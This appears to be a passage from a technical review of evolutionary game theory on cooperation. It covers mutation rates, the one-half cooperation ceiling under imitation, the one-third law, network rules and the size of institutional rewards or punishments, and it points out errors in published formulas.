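Rare mutation may be a poor assumption for social behaviour, because people who imitate one another also experiment, perhaps often. A formula that holds for any mutation rate follows from the average change in the share of cooperators, x = i/N, in one step.

Under weak selection, the player picked for copying is a cooperator with probability x + βδx(1 − x). With probability 1 − u the new player keeps that strategy, and with probability u it chooses at random. The new player then replaces a random player, who was a cooperator with probability x. The expected change in x is therefore

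(1/N) × [(1 − u)βδ x(1 − x) + u(1/2 − x)].

The first term is the push of selection. It is strongest when the population is evenly split and vanishes when the population is uniform, since selection has nothing to act on if everyone behaves alike. The second term is the pull of mutation towards one half. In the long run the average change must be zero, so

p = 1/2 + [(1 − u)/u] × βδ × (average of x(1 − x)).

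Because β already multiplies the average, a first-order result needs only its value under neutral drift. That value, H, follows from a second balance, since the mean of i² cannot change in the long run either. The expected change in i² is 2i times the expected change in i, plus the probability that i changes at all. Under neutral drift the expected change in i is u(1/2 − x), and the probability of a change is 2(1 − u)x(1 − x) + u/2. Averaging these terms gives

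2Nu(H − 1/4) + 2(1 − u)H + u/2 = 0, and hence H = (N − 1)u / (4[1 + (N − 1)u]).

Inserting H into the expression for p yields

p ≈ 1/2 + β(N − 1)δ(1 − u) / (4[1 + (N − 1)u]).

When u approaches zero this becomes the rare-mutation formula, and when u = 1 everyone chooses at random and p is one half. In a large population playing the donation game, it simplifies to

p ≈ 1/2 − βNc(1 − u) / (4(1 + Nu)).

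Antal, Traulsen and colleagues (2008), in *Mutation—selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies*, derived a general formula that provides a check. They define u in the same way. For a game with k strategies in a large population, the long-run share of a given strategy is

(1/k) × [1 + βN(1 − u)(L + NuH′) / ((1 + Nu)(2 + Nu))].

Here L measures the strategy's performance against each rival in a two-way contest, which matters most when mutation is rare. H′ is the difference between its payoff and the population average when all strategies are equally common, which matters most when mutation is frequent. For a cooperator in the donation game, L = −c and H′ = −c/2, so L + NuH′ = −c(2 + Nu)/2. The factor 2 + Nu cancels, which gives the formula above. Antal, Traulsen and colleagues also simulated a three-strategy game with 30 players and β × N = 0.09, and the simulated shares agreed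 closely with their formula.

Because of this cancellation, the mutation rate in a game with two strategies affects how far p is from one half, but not whether it is above or below. With three or more strategies, the mutation rate can also change which strategy is most common.

The table uses the donation game with N = 50, b = 2, c = 1 and β = 0.001. The middle column gives the share of time in which both strategies are present under neutral drift.

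| Mutation rate u | Time in mixed states | Cooperation level p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.1% | 0.4873 |
| 0.001 | 10.5% | 0.4879 |
| 0.01 | 64% | 0.4915 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.4981 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.5 |

At u = 0.001, the population contains both cooperators and defectors about a tenth of the time, but the rare-mutation formula for the long-run cooperation level p is off by only 0.0006. The formula is accurate for p when Nu is small, which is a weaker condition than the one needed to approximate the whole distribution by two states. The effect of selection on p falls to half its rare-mutation value when u = 1/(N + 1), which is about 0.02 here, or roughly one mutation per generation of N steps.

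Frequent mutation also removes most of the disadvantage of large populations. With 5,000 players and β = 0.001, p is 0.007 if mutation is rare, but the formula gives 0.476 if u = 0.01. Since β × N × |δ| is about 5, the first-order expansion behind the formula is not guaranteed to work here. However, random fluctuations are small in such a large population, so p should be close to 0.475, the value of x at which selection and mutation cancel. When Nu is large, p differs from one half by about βc(1 − u)/(4u), which does not depend on N. A low level of cooperation in a large population therefore requires rare mutation as well as a payoff disadvantage.

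The copying rule affects the long-run level slightly more than it affected fixation. Under the Fermi rule, about half of the comparisons end without copying, but mutation continues at its full rate. Mutation therefore has about twice the effect, and the term (N − 1)u in the denominator becomes (2N − 1)u. At u = 0.01, the level in the example is 0.4937 instead of 0.4915. The difference disappears when mutation is rare. Antal, Traulsen and colleagues found identical results for pairwise comparison and the Moran process because in their version of pairwise comparison one of the two players always copies the other.

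In the donation game, more mutation always increases cooperation, but only by making behaviour more random. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (2026) found the same pattern on networks whenever selection opposes cooperation at every mutation rate. Where selection always favours cooperation, the level falls towards one half as mutation increases, and in some cases it falls and then rises again. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) found that cooperation in repeated games can instead be highest at intermediate mutation rates and intermediate selection strengths. High cooperation there requires enough mutation to supply cooperative strategies, but not so much that it erodes them.

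### Which of two strategies is more common?

Sometimes it matters only whether p is above or below 1/2. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) calls a strategy favoured if it is more abundant in the long run than under neutral drift. Under the earlier test, selection favours a strategy if its fixation probability exceeds 1/N. Both strategies can pass that test in the same game, but only one can have a long-run share above 1/2.

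The two tests also weight the payoff gap differently. Fixation depends most on the gap when the mutant is rare, but the long-run level under rare mutation depends on the ratio ρ_C/ρ_D, which weights every mixed state equally. If the gap changes linearly with the number of cooperators, the more common strategy is therefore the one with the higher payoff when half the population cooperates, whereas the one-third law compares payoffs when about a third cooperates. In the donation game and the linear public goods game, the gap is constant, so the two tests always agree.

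Antal, Nowak and Traulsen extended the long-run test to any mutation rate and, for many processes, any selection strength. They consider two strategies, A and B. An A player earns a against another A player and b against a B player, while a B player earns c against A and d against B. These letters are payoffs here, not the costs and benefits of the donation game. Strategy A is more common in the long run if and only if

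a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2).

The proof uses symmetry. When the two sides are equal, A's advantage with j players of type A equals its disadvantage with N − j, so gaining an A player in the first state is as likely as losing one in the second. The stationary distribution is therefore symmetric, and each strategy has an average share of one half. Raising a or b makes gaining an A player more likely and losing one less likely in some states, so A becomes the more common strategy. Raising c or d has the opposite effect.

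The argument requires payoffs that add up over separate encounters and a copying rule that depends only on the payoff difference. The Fermi rule and the Moran process with exponential fitness meet the second requirement at any selection strength, but the Moran process with linear fitness meets it only in the limit of weak selection.

In one example from the paper, a = 10, b = 3, c = 11 and d = 1. The condition reduces to N > 18, so A is more common in populations of 19 or more and B in populations of 17 or fewer. If players could meet themselves, the condition would be a + b > c + d, which holds here for any population size.

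In the donation game, the four payoffs in the same order are b − c, −c, b and 0, with b and c again standing for benefit and cost. Subtracting the right-hand side of the condition from the left gives

(N − 2)(b − c) − Nc − Nb = −2[(N − 1)c + b],

which is negative for every positive b and c. The donation game therefore never meets the condition, and p is below one half at any mutation rate short of one. A larger benefit does not help. Allowing players to meet themselves would not help either, since a + b − c − d would still be −2 times the cost.

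### The one-half ceiling

The result of Antal, Nowak and Traulsen applies to identical players in two-player games. In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026) proved a similar limit for populations in which players may differ in their payoffs and contributions and the game may involve everyone at once. Their theorem covers copying rules that depend only on players' current payoffs, which they call "purely extrinsic". The Moran process and the Fermi rule are both of this kind. If every defector earns more than every cooperator in every mixed state, and mutation is equally likely to produce either strategy, the long-run share of cooperators cannot exceed one half.

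The proof compares the real population with an imaginary one that drifts neutrally.

1. In any mixed state, take the lowest payoff among the defectors and give it to everyone. Every cooperator's payoff rises and no defector's does. This change makes it at least as likely that the next step adds a cooperator, and no more likely that it adds a defector. The real process is therefore at least as unfavourable to cooperation as neutral drift in every state.
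2. With equal payoffs, exchanging the labels "cooperator" and "defector" changes nothing about the process. Under neutral drift, the long-run share of cooperators is therefore exactly one half.
3. An advantage at one step must not turn into a disadvantage later. Take two neutral populations, the second of which has cooperators wherever the first does and perhaps elsewhere too. Use the same random draws in both, so that the same player copies the same role model or undergoes the same mutation. The second population never falls behind. Combined with the first step, this means that a real population that starts level with a neutral one can be paired with it so that it never has more cooperators, and its long-run average cannot be higher.

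The argument requires mutation to be symmetric; otherwise the second step fails, as the earlier example with p = 0.655 shows. It holds without weak selection, rare mutation or a constant gap.

Foster and colleagues also calculated the long-run level exactly for populations of two to eight players with unequal contributions. All players shared a single pool, and the multiplier r ranged from one half to one and a half times the population size. The level never exceeded one half in any of the 28,000 parameter combinations for the Moran process or the 28,000 for the Fermi rule. Simulations with up to 100 players gave the same result. Since the theorem already has a proof, the calculations are more useful for showing how the two rules behave below one half. Under the Fermi rule, r has no effect because the shared pool cancels out of every comparison. Under the Moran process with linear fitness,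 cooperation mostly rises with r, because a larger pool raises everyone's fitness and makes the cost of contributing smaller relative to it.

The ceiling is most surprising when r is greater than N, because contributing then raises a player's own payoff, though the player still earns less than the defectors. Suppose eight players share one pool with r = 12 and c = 1. Each contribution returns 1.5 to the contributor, a net gain of 0.5, and everyone earns 11 if all contribute and nothing if none do. With exponential fitness, β = 0.1 and rare mutation, p is 1/(1 + exp(0.7)), or about 0.33, so the population spends about two thirds of its time earning nothing.

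### Rules that exceed the ceiling

The outcome changes if players do not learn by comparing themselves with others. Under introspection dynamics, a player compares its current payoff with what it would earn by switching while everyone else stays the same. It then switches with a probability given by the Fermi function of the difference. Foster, Knight and Krapohl derived the long-run level in another 2026 paper, *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, for games in which the gain from switching does not depend on the other players. With symmetric mutation and identical players, and with g for the gain from switching to cooperation,

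p = (1 − u)/(1 + exp(−βg)) + u/2.

The formula is simple because each player's choice is independent of the others'. Whenever a player reconsiders, it cooperates with probability p, whatever it did before.

When everyone shares one pool, g = c(r/N − 1), which is positive exactly when r exceeds N. In the example with eight players, g is 0.5 and p is about 0.51 without mutation, compared with 0.33 under imitation. If players meet in random groups of n, the threshold becomes r = n by the same reasoning. For groups of five in a population of 50, the threshold is 5 under introspection and 5.44 under imitation, so when r is between these values, introspective players cooperate more than half the time and imitators less than half.

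Introspection doesn't raise cooperation above one half in the donation game, because g = −c there, but it brings cooperation much closer to one half than imitation does. For b = 2 and c = 1, introspective players without mutation reach p = 0.4975 at β = 0.01 and 0.475 at β = 0.1, whereas 50 imitators with rare mutation reach 0.375 and 0.006. Imitators fall further short because imitation spreads a small disadvantage through the whole population, while an introspective player responds only to its own cost. To first order, the shortfall is βc/4 for introspective players and β[(N − 1)c + b]/4 for imitators, which is 51 times as large in this example.

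Under aspiration dynamics, players compare their payoff with a target and are more likely to switch strategies the further they fall short of it. In the calculations by Foster and colleagues, cooperation under this rule also exceeded one half only when r was greater than N. The target has to separate the two strategies. If it is very low, defectors are content and rarely switch. If it is higher than even cooperators can earn, everyone is dissatisfied and switches almost at random, which brings cooperation back towards one half. The advantage shrinks in larger populations, and with 100 players the simulated level of cooperation was only just above one half.

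For both rules, 90 per cent of the parameter combinations with r above N exceeded the ceiling, and none with r below N did. The other 10 per cent are probably the combinations with a selection strength of zero, one of the ten strengths tested, at which p is exactly one half. The paper also mixes the two kinds of learner in a population of eight. When r exceeds N, enough introspective players raise cooperation above one half despite the imitators, and the number required grows with the imitators' selection strength. When r is below N, adding introspective players reduces cooperation.

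If all players imitate and mutation is symmetric, the long-run share of cooperators, p, can exceed one half only if defectors do not always earn more than cooperators. In the two games here, the payoff gap (a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's) must be positive. The public goods game with 50 players, groups of five and r = 6 has a gap of about 0.10, and p is 0.501 at β = 0.001 with rare mutation. An institution that rewards cooperators or punishes defectors can make the gap positive in the donation game too.

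## When does selection favour cooperation without an institution?

In a single donation game, the payoff gap is negative in every mixed state, so selection always opposes cooperators. The gap can turn positive in some states if players meet repeatedly, if the return on a public good depends on how many contribute, or if players interact and learn only among neighbours. The gap then usually varies with the number of cooperators, so cooperation can pass one of the two tests of success and fail the other. A lone cooperator may have a fixation probability above 1/N even though cooperators make up less than half of the population in the long run, or the reverse may hold.

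### Repeated play

The earlier example of tit-for-tat against constant defection lasted ten rounds. Suppose now that two players meet for t rounds on average, with the same payoffs in each round: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a defector who meets a cooperator, who gets 0. Tit-for-tat loses only the first round against a constant defector. The total payoffs are:

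| | Against tit-for-tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3t | t − 1 |
| Constant defection | t + 4 | t |

If t is above 2, each strategy is the best reply to itself, so tit-for-tat does worse than the other strategy when it is rare and better when it is common. In a large population where a share x plays tit-for-tat, its payoff advantage is (2t − 3)x − 1, which is zero at x* = 1/(2t − 3). This share is the invasion barrier, and with ten rounds it is 1/17, or about six per cent. Below the barrier, tit-for-tat dies out in an infinite population, but in a finite one it may cross the barrier through a few chance increases.

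### The one-third law

How low must the barrier be for selection to favour a lone invader? Let strategy A earn a against A and b against B, and let B earn c against A and d against B. As in the earlier condition for abundance, these letters are payoffs, not benefits and costs. With i players of type A, the gap between A and B is

δ_i = [a(i − 1) + b(N − i) − ci − d(N − i − 1)]/(N − 1).

This gap changes linearly with i, so under weak selection A's fixation probability exceeds 1/N if the gap is positive at i = (N + 1)/3, the average of i under the fixation weights N − i. Substituting this number for i gives the condition

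a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

Nowak and colleagues derived it for any population size. In a large population it simplifies to

a + 2b > c + 2d.

If each strategy is the best reply to itself, so that a > c and d > b, the invasion barrier is x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d). Selection favours a lone A if the inequality holds, which here means that a − c is more than twice d − b, or equivalently that x* < 1/3.

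*The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics* (Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak, 2007) explains the figure of one-third by counting whom players meet during an invasion attempt. Under neutral drift, a process that starts with one mutant spends an average of N/j steps with j mutants. When there are few mutants, most steps change nothing, because one resident replaces another. On average, 2(N − j)/N of the N/j steps change the number of mutants. In a population of 50, the process spends an average of 50 steps with one mutant, about two of which change the number of mutants, and two steps with 25 mutants, one of which does.

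With j mutants present, each mutant has j − 1 mutants and N − j residents as possible partners. Over all the steps that matter, its encounters with mutants and with residents are in the ratio N − 2 to 2N − 1, or 48 to 99 in a population of 50. Mutants and residents both meet residents about twice as often as they meet mutants, because most invasions fail while mutants are few and even successful ones start from low numbers. The average payoffs during an invasion are therefore close to (a + 2b)/3 for mutants and (c + 2d)/3 for residents, and the law compares these two averages. Weak selection changes the number of visits to each j only slightly, so the neutral counts are enough to first order.

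Ohtsuki and colleagues also see a practical use for comparing two types at a frequency of one third. It takes far fewer experiments than measuring a fixation probability directly, which would require a number comparable to the population size.

### How many rounds are enough?

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition for a lone tit-for-tat player becomes t > (6N + 3)/(2(N − 2)).

| Population size N | Rounds needed, more than |
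|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 6.75 |
| 10 | 3.94 |
| 50 | 3.16 |
| Very large | 3 |

In a population of two, selection does not favour cooperation however many rounds are played, because the defector's first-round gain comes entirely at the expense of its only competitor.

The law applies when the weak-selection limit is taken before the large-population limit. If selection strength is fixed instead, the barrier eventually outweighs chance as the population grows. Nowak and colleagues found that intermediate population sizes are best for starting cooperation. In very small populations, helping a competitor is too great a disadvantage, and in very large ones, selection against rare tit-for-tat players is too strong. The intermediate range can be wide, running from four players to roughly 95,000 for ten rounds, exponential fitness and β = 0.001.

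Wu, Traulsen and Gokhale (2013) proved in *Dynamic Properties of Evolutionary Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* that, under exponential fitness, an invader's fixation probability either rises steadily with selection strength, falls steadily, or rises to a single peak and then falls. If weak selection lowers the probability below 1/N, stronger selection therefore cannot raise it back. In a large population, the highest barrier a favoured invader can face is thus one third.

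Selection can also favour cooperation in the donation game if the game is repeated. With a benefit of 2, a cost of 1 and 50 players, selection favours a lone tit-for-tat player if there are more than 4.19 rounds. With ten rounds and β = 0.001, its Nρ is about 1.05 and its long-run share under rare mutation is about 0.54, compared with 0.975 and 0.487 for cooperators in the single game.

A favourable result for tit-for-tat against constant defection alone does not guarantee cooperation when more strategies are present. Players who always cooperate earn as much as tit-for-tat players when there are no defectors, so they can spread by drift and make the population easier for defectors to invade.

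### Invading and being more common

Under rare mutation, the long-run level depends instead on the gap at an even split. In a large population, A is the more common strategy if

a + b > c + d.

Economists call this risk dominance, and it means that the barrier lies below one half. In the repeated game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, risk dominance requires an average of more than 2.5 rounds, whereas a lone invader needs more than 3 to be favoured. A game averaging 2.75 rounds therefore meets the first requirement but fails the second. A snowdrift game can fail the first and meet the second. Suppose two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and getting home is worth 13 to each. Clearing the road costs 10, which they split if both shovel.

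| Game | a, b, c, d | Invasion: a + 2b against c + 2d | Abundance: a + b against c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated game, 2.75 rounds | 8.25, 1.75, 6.75, 2.75 | 11.75 < 12.25: fails | 10 > 9.5: holds |
| Snowdrift game | 8, 3, 13, 0 | 14 > 13: holds | 11 < 13: fails |

In the repeated game with 50 players and β = 0.001, Nρ is 0.9935 for a lone tit-for-tat player and 0.9865 for a lone defector. Both are less likely to fix than a neutral mutant, because each strategy is at a disadvantage when rare. The defector is the less likely of the two, so a tit-for-tat population lasts slightly longer than a population of defectors, and the long-run share of tit-for-tat is 0.502.

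In the snowdrift game each strategy does better when it is rare, and in a large population both fixation probabilities exceed 1/N. A driver who shovels among shirkers gains 3, but a shirker among shovellers gains 5, so shirking is more common in the long run. Gokhale and Traulsen (2010) state in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse* that in a two-player game a strategy whose fixation probability exceeds 1/N cannot be the less common one in the long run, but shovelling is a counterexample. The population tends towards the mixture at which the payoffs are equal, so there is no barrier. The inequality a + 2b > c + 2d still applies, but here it means that cooperators make up more than a third of that mixture.

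A similar difference arises when cooperation improves the environment. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, study donation games in which a cooperator's gift is worth more after both players have cooperated. In a large well-mixed population, selection favours a lone cooperator only if the extra benefit exceeds three times the cost of cooperating, but cooperators are more common than defectors if it exceeds twice the cost. Both thresholds follow from the two inequalities above.

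### The law for groups

In a group of n players, a player's payoff depends on k, the number of A players among the other n − 1. Let an A player earn a_k and a B player b_k. Kurokawa and Ihara found the large-population conditions in 2009, and Gokhale and Traulsen derived versions for any population size. In a large population, selection favours a lone A if

Σ (n − k) a_k > Σ (n − k) b_k,

and A is the more common strategy under rare mutation if

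Σ a_k > Σ b_k,

where both sums run from k = 0 to n − 1.

The weights come from averaging over all possible shares x of A in the population. At a given x, the number k of A players among the co-players follows a binomial distribution. For the long-run level, all values of x count equally, so each k is equally likely. For an invasion, the weight of x is proportional to 1 − x, so the weight of k is proportional to n − k. In pairs the weights are 2 and 1, as in the one-third law. In groups of five they are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so an A player's payoff when it is the only one in its group counts five times as much as its payoff in a group of only A players.

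With three or more players, the payoff gap may be nonlinear in x. The location of the barrier then no longer determines whether selection favours an invader. A threshold game shows how much the two conditions can differ. Every member of a group of five receives v if at least m members contribute, and each contributor pays c whether or not the group reaches the threshold. A contribution changes the outcome only if exactly m − 1 others contribute. The table gives the value that v/c must exceed in a large population.

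| Contributors needed (m) | Lone cooperator favoured | Cooperators more common, rare mutation | Cooperators more common, frequent mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 16 |

A low threshold helps a lone cooperator because its contribution can bring the group to the threshold while cooperators are still rare. Under rare mutation, the threshold does not affect which strategy is more common. If mutation is frequent enough to keep the population near an even split, most groups contain two or three cooperators, and a contribution is most likely to be decisive when the threshold m is 3. The mutation rate can change which of two strategies is more common in group games, although it never does so in two-player games.

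### Public goods with changing returns

The constant value of 5 in the table is an instance of a more general result. Let r(j) be the multiplier when j members contribute, so that each member receives j × r(j) × c/n. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* shows that, for any such function and rare mutation,

p ≈ 1/2 + (βc/4) × [r(n)(N − n)/n − (N − 1)].

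The formula depends on the multiplier only through r(n), its value in a group where everyone contributes. As in the linear game, cooperators are more common than defectors if r(n) exceeds n(N − 1)/(N − n), which is 5.44 for groups of five among 50 players. Only r(n) matters because the long-run level weights all group compositions equally, so the amounts that successive contributions add to each member's return can be summed. From the first contribution to the last, they total r(n)c, the return per member in a full group, however that total is spread over the steps.

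The paper tested the formula in simulations with 100 players, groups of five and β = 0.01. The multiplier changed with the number of contributors linearly, along a curve or in a single jump. When r(n) was the same, all three shapes gave nearly the same level of cooperation, which rose above one half near the predicted threshold of 5.21. The shape can matter at other mutation rates, as the frequent-mutation column of the threshold game shows.

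A lone cooperator's prospects do depend on the shape. Inserting these payoffs into the invasion condition shows that, in a large population, the average of r(j), with each value weighted by j, must exceed n. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* considers a multiplier that changes in a straight line from r₁ for one contributor to r_n for a full group. The weighted average is then (r₁ + 2r_n)/3, so the condition is

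r₁ + 2r_n > 3n.

With 50 players the right-hand side is 16.33 instead of 15 for groups of five. The next table uses c = 1 and β = 0.001.

| r₁ | r_n | Nρ_C | Nρ_D | p, rare mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.989 | 1.011 | 0.4945 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.501 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.004 | 0.981 | 0.506 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.0025 | 1.0065 | 0.499 |

Both kinds of invader can do worse than a neutral mutant under economies of scale, where r_n is larger than r₁ (second row), and both can do better under diminishing returns (last row). The paper's text swaps these two cases, although its formulas are consistent with the table.

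In these results, cooperation does not succeed where every contribution returns less than it costs. In a large population, the condition r(n) > n means that a contribution repays its contributor on average over the n steps from an empty pool to a full one. If the return varies, there can therefore be a dilemma at some group compositions and not at others. Defectors still earn c more than cooperators within any mixed group, but cooperators can have the higher average in the population because some of them are in groups where everyone contributes, while some defectors are in groups where no one does. If the whole population plays as one group, this advantage disappears, and selection does not favour cooperation under any return function.

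### Neighbours instead of strangers

In a network, players interact with and copy only their neighbours. Copying makes neighbours alike, so cooperators receive more gifts than they would from random partners. In 2006 Ohtsuki, Hauert, Lieberman and Nowak found a simple rule for the donation game on large networks where everyone has k neighbours. With b and c once more standing for benefit and cost, selection favours cooperators if

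b/c > k.

The rule requires "death-birth" updating, in which a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* also describes this step as social learning, where a random player reconsiders its strategy and copies a neighbour, more likely a fitter one.

The rule follows from how closely related players' strategies are. Let η_m be the average time back to the common ancestor of two players who are m random steps apart. For the donation game, the general condition of Zhang and colleagues reduces to

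b(η₃ − η₁) > cη₂.

Two neighbours of an empty place are two steps apart, so the cost is multiplied by η₂. Each receives gifts from its own neighbours, who are one step from it and three steps from its rival. If everyone has k neighbours, η₁, η₂ and η₃ are in proportion to N − 1, N − 2 and N − 3 + N/k, and for N above 2k the condition becomes

b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

In a large population, the right-hand side approaches k. With 50 players, it is 2.09 for two neighbours, 4.57 for four and 16 for ten. With 25 or more neighbours, no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. The running example, with b = 2 and c = 1, narrowly fails the condition even when the players form a ring, where each has two neighbours.

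Uneven networks can require a higher ratio than their average number of neighbours suggests. Zhang and colleagues calculated a required ratio of about 9.9 for a network with a few very well-connected players and an average of just under six neighbours. In a star, where one central player is everyone else's only neighbour, no ratio is high enough for selection to favour cooperation. Wang and Su found that public goods games can support cooperation even on a star, because the players take part in several overlapping groups.

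The Moran step used so far has the opposite order. A player chosen by fitness is copied first, and on a network the copy then replaces a random neighbour. Rivals are now one step apart, so a cooperator's gifts go to the players it competes with for places. The condition becomes b(η₂ − η₁) > cη₁, or −b > (N − 1)c, which no positive benefit and cost satisfy. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* obtains the same condition and notes that it also applies to a well-mixed population. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, showed that no starting arrangement of cooperators changes this result if all players have the same number of neighbours. Pairwise comparison, the rule used in most work on incentives, does not favour cooperation on such networks either.

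Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, object that the success of cooperation should not depend on the order of birth and death, since real populations follow no strict order. They propose a mixed process that uses death-birth updating for a fraction q of its steps and birth-death updating for the rest. Because the effects of the two add under weak selection, selection in a large population favours cooperation only if b/c exceeds k/q, or 2k when the steps are evenly split. Cooperation can therefore be favoured whenever q is above zero, but the required ratio is very high when q is small.

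A population can also be structured as separate groups linked by migration. *Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games (2024)* extends the one-third law to a population of many large groups, weighting each group's payoffs by the group's expected contribution to future generations.

Mutation makes the network rule harder to satisfy because it breaks up clusters of cooperators. On a large network with four neighbours per player and no short loops, when mutation is rare, cooperators make up more than half of the population in the long run if b/c exceeds 4. This threshold rises to about 4.08 at a mutation rate of u = 0.01 and 4.8 at u = 0.1. Mutation can also remove an effect on fixation probabilities. In Zhang and colleagues' snowdrift game, a benefit that changes with the players' behaviour alters a lone cooperator's chance of taking over, but with mutation the lower of the two benefits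 does not affect whether cooperators exceed half of the population.

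## How large must a reward or punishment be to reach a given level of cooperation?

An outside institution can raise cooperation even if players meet only once and in random pairs or groups. Duong and Han consider an institution, such as the United Nations or the European Union, that either rewards every cooperator or punishes every defector, spending θ on each player it targets. At an efficiency of one, a reward raises a cooperator's payoff by θ and a punishment lowers a defector's by the same amount.

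Both schemes change the payoff gap from δ to δ + θ. Under the Fermi rule and the Moran process with exponential fitness, only payoff differences affect the direction of change, so a reward and a punishment of the same size have the same effect on cooperation. They differ in what they cost and in how well off they leave the players. The new gap is still constant, so the earlier formula for rare mutation applies with δ + θ in place of δ:

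p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(N − 1)(δ + θ))).

In the donation game with N = 50, b = 2, c = 1 and β = 0.01, the long-run level without an institution is 0.375. An incentive of 1 raises it to 0.495, an incentive of 2 to 0.615 and an incentive of 5 to 0.874.

### The smallest sufficient incentive

Suppose that the institution wants cooperators to make up at least a share ω of the population in the long run. The formula above means that the odds of cooperation, p/(1 − p), equal exp(β(N − 1)(δ + θ)). These odds must be at least ω/(1 − ω). Taking logarithms and solving for θ gives

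θ ≥ ln(ω/(1 − ω))/((N − 1)β) − δ.

The table shows the smallest sufficient θ in the same donation game.

| Target share ω | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.6 | 9.3 | 1.87 | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| 0.7 | 18.3 | 2.77 | 1.21 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 45.9 | 5.52 | 1.49 | 1.09 |
| 0.99 | 94.8 | 10.4 | 1.98 | 1.13 |

An incentive of −δ, or about 1.04, cancels the cooperators' disadvantage. Anything beyond that gives cooperators an advantage, and the target level of cooperation determines the required product of β and this advantage. If β is ten times smaller, the advantage must therefore be ten times larger. At β = 0.001, a target of 0.7 requires an advantage of 17.3, so the institution must spend about 18 times the cost of cooperating on each player it rewards or punishes. Each tenfold increase in the odds of cooperation requires raising θ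 by another 47, whether the level rises from 50 to 91 per cent or from 91 to 99 per cent.

The choice of game matters little when selection is weak. In the public goods game with groups of five and r = 3, the incentive has to offset a disadvantage of only 0.45, but reaching 70% cooperation at β = 0.001 still takes an incentive of 17.7. At β = 1 it takes 0.47, less than half of what is needed in the donation game.

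Population size matters more. With 1,000 players and β = 0.001, reaching a cooperation level of 0.7 in the donation game requires an incentive of only 1.85, because the cooperators' advantage acts in 999 mixed states, compared with 49 in a population of 50.

A high target also takes the population out of the weak-selection regime, however small β is. For ω = 0.7, the product of β, N and the new gap is about 0.86, not far below one. The first-order formula would still be close for this incentive, predicting a level of 0.712, but for the incentive that achieves 0.99 it would predict an impossible level of 1.65.

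As long as β is above zero, a large enough incentive θ can raise cooperation to any level below one, as Duong and Han's formula implies. Their statement that incentives make little difference under weak selection, however strong they are, holds only for an incentive of a given size. At β = 0.001, for example, spending 2 on each target raises cooperation only from 0.487 to 0.512.

### Why θ = −δ gives exactly one half

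When θ equals −δ, cooperators and defectors earn the same in every state. The population then drifts neutrally, so the long-run level is one half. This holds at any selection strength and any mutation rate, as long as mutation is symmetric.

In the donation game, −δ is c + b/(N − 1), slightly more than the cost of cooperating. Repaying only the cost leaves cooperators' payoff b/(N − 1) below defectors', because their donations still benefit their competitors. With this repayment, the factor N − 1 cancels in the exponent, so p is 1/(1 + exp(βb)) for any population size. With b = 2, this is 0.495 at β = 0.01, but only 0.12 at β = 1. Under strong selection, a small error in the incentive can therefore greatly change the level of cooperation. At β = 1, raising θ from 1 to 1.06 increases cooperation from 12 to 72 per cent.

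More frequent mutation doesn't change the incentive needed to reach a cooperation level of one half, but higher levels require a larger incentive. The earlier formula for any mutation rate u also holds with δ + θ in place of δ. At β = 0.001, a target of 0.55 requires an incentive of about 5.1 if mutation is rare, 7.2 if u = 0.01 and 28 if u = 0.1. No incentive can raise the level above 1 − u/2, because mutation turns at least a fraction u/2 of new players into defectors.

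### Corrections to the published formulas

Duong and Han print the fixation probabilities with the sign of the exponent reversed. Each factor in the product should be T⁻/T⁺ = exp(−β(δ + θ)), matching the ratio that Wu and colleagues give for the Fermi rule, but the printed factor simplifies to exp(β(δ + θ)). With θ = 2 and β = 0.01 in the donation game, a lone cooperator's Nρ is 1.25, but the printed formula gives 0.78, which would mean that the incentive harms cooperators. The paper's ratio of the two fixation probabilities is correct, so the long-run level and the required θ are correct too. Duong, Durbac and Han make the same error in *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (2022), *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* (2024) and *Cost of institutional incentives for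 promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (2025).

The required θ falls as β increases for targets above one half and rises for targets below it. At exactly one half, β has no effect. The logarithm of the odds is positive for targets above one half, so dividing it by a larger β gives a smaller θ, as in the table. A target of 0.4 requires a θ of 0.21 at β = 0.01 and 0.96 at β = 0.1. All four papers also get this backwards, stating that the required θ rises with β for targets of one half or more and falls with β for lower targets.

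The last correction concerns efficiency. If spending θ changes the target's payoff by aθ, the new gap is δ + aθ, and the condition becomes

θ ≥ (1/a) × [ln(ω/(1 − ω))/((N − 1)β) − δ].

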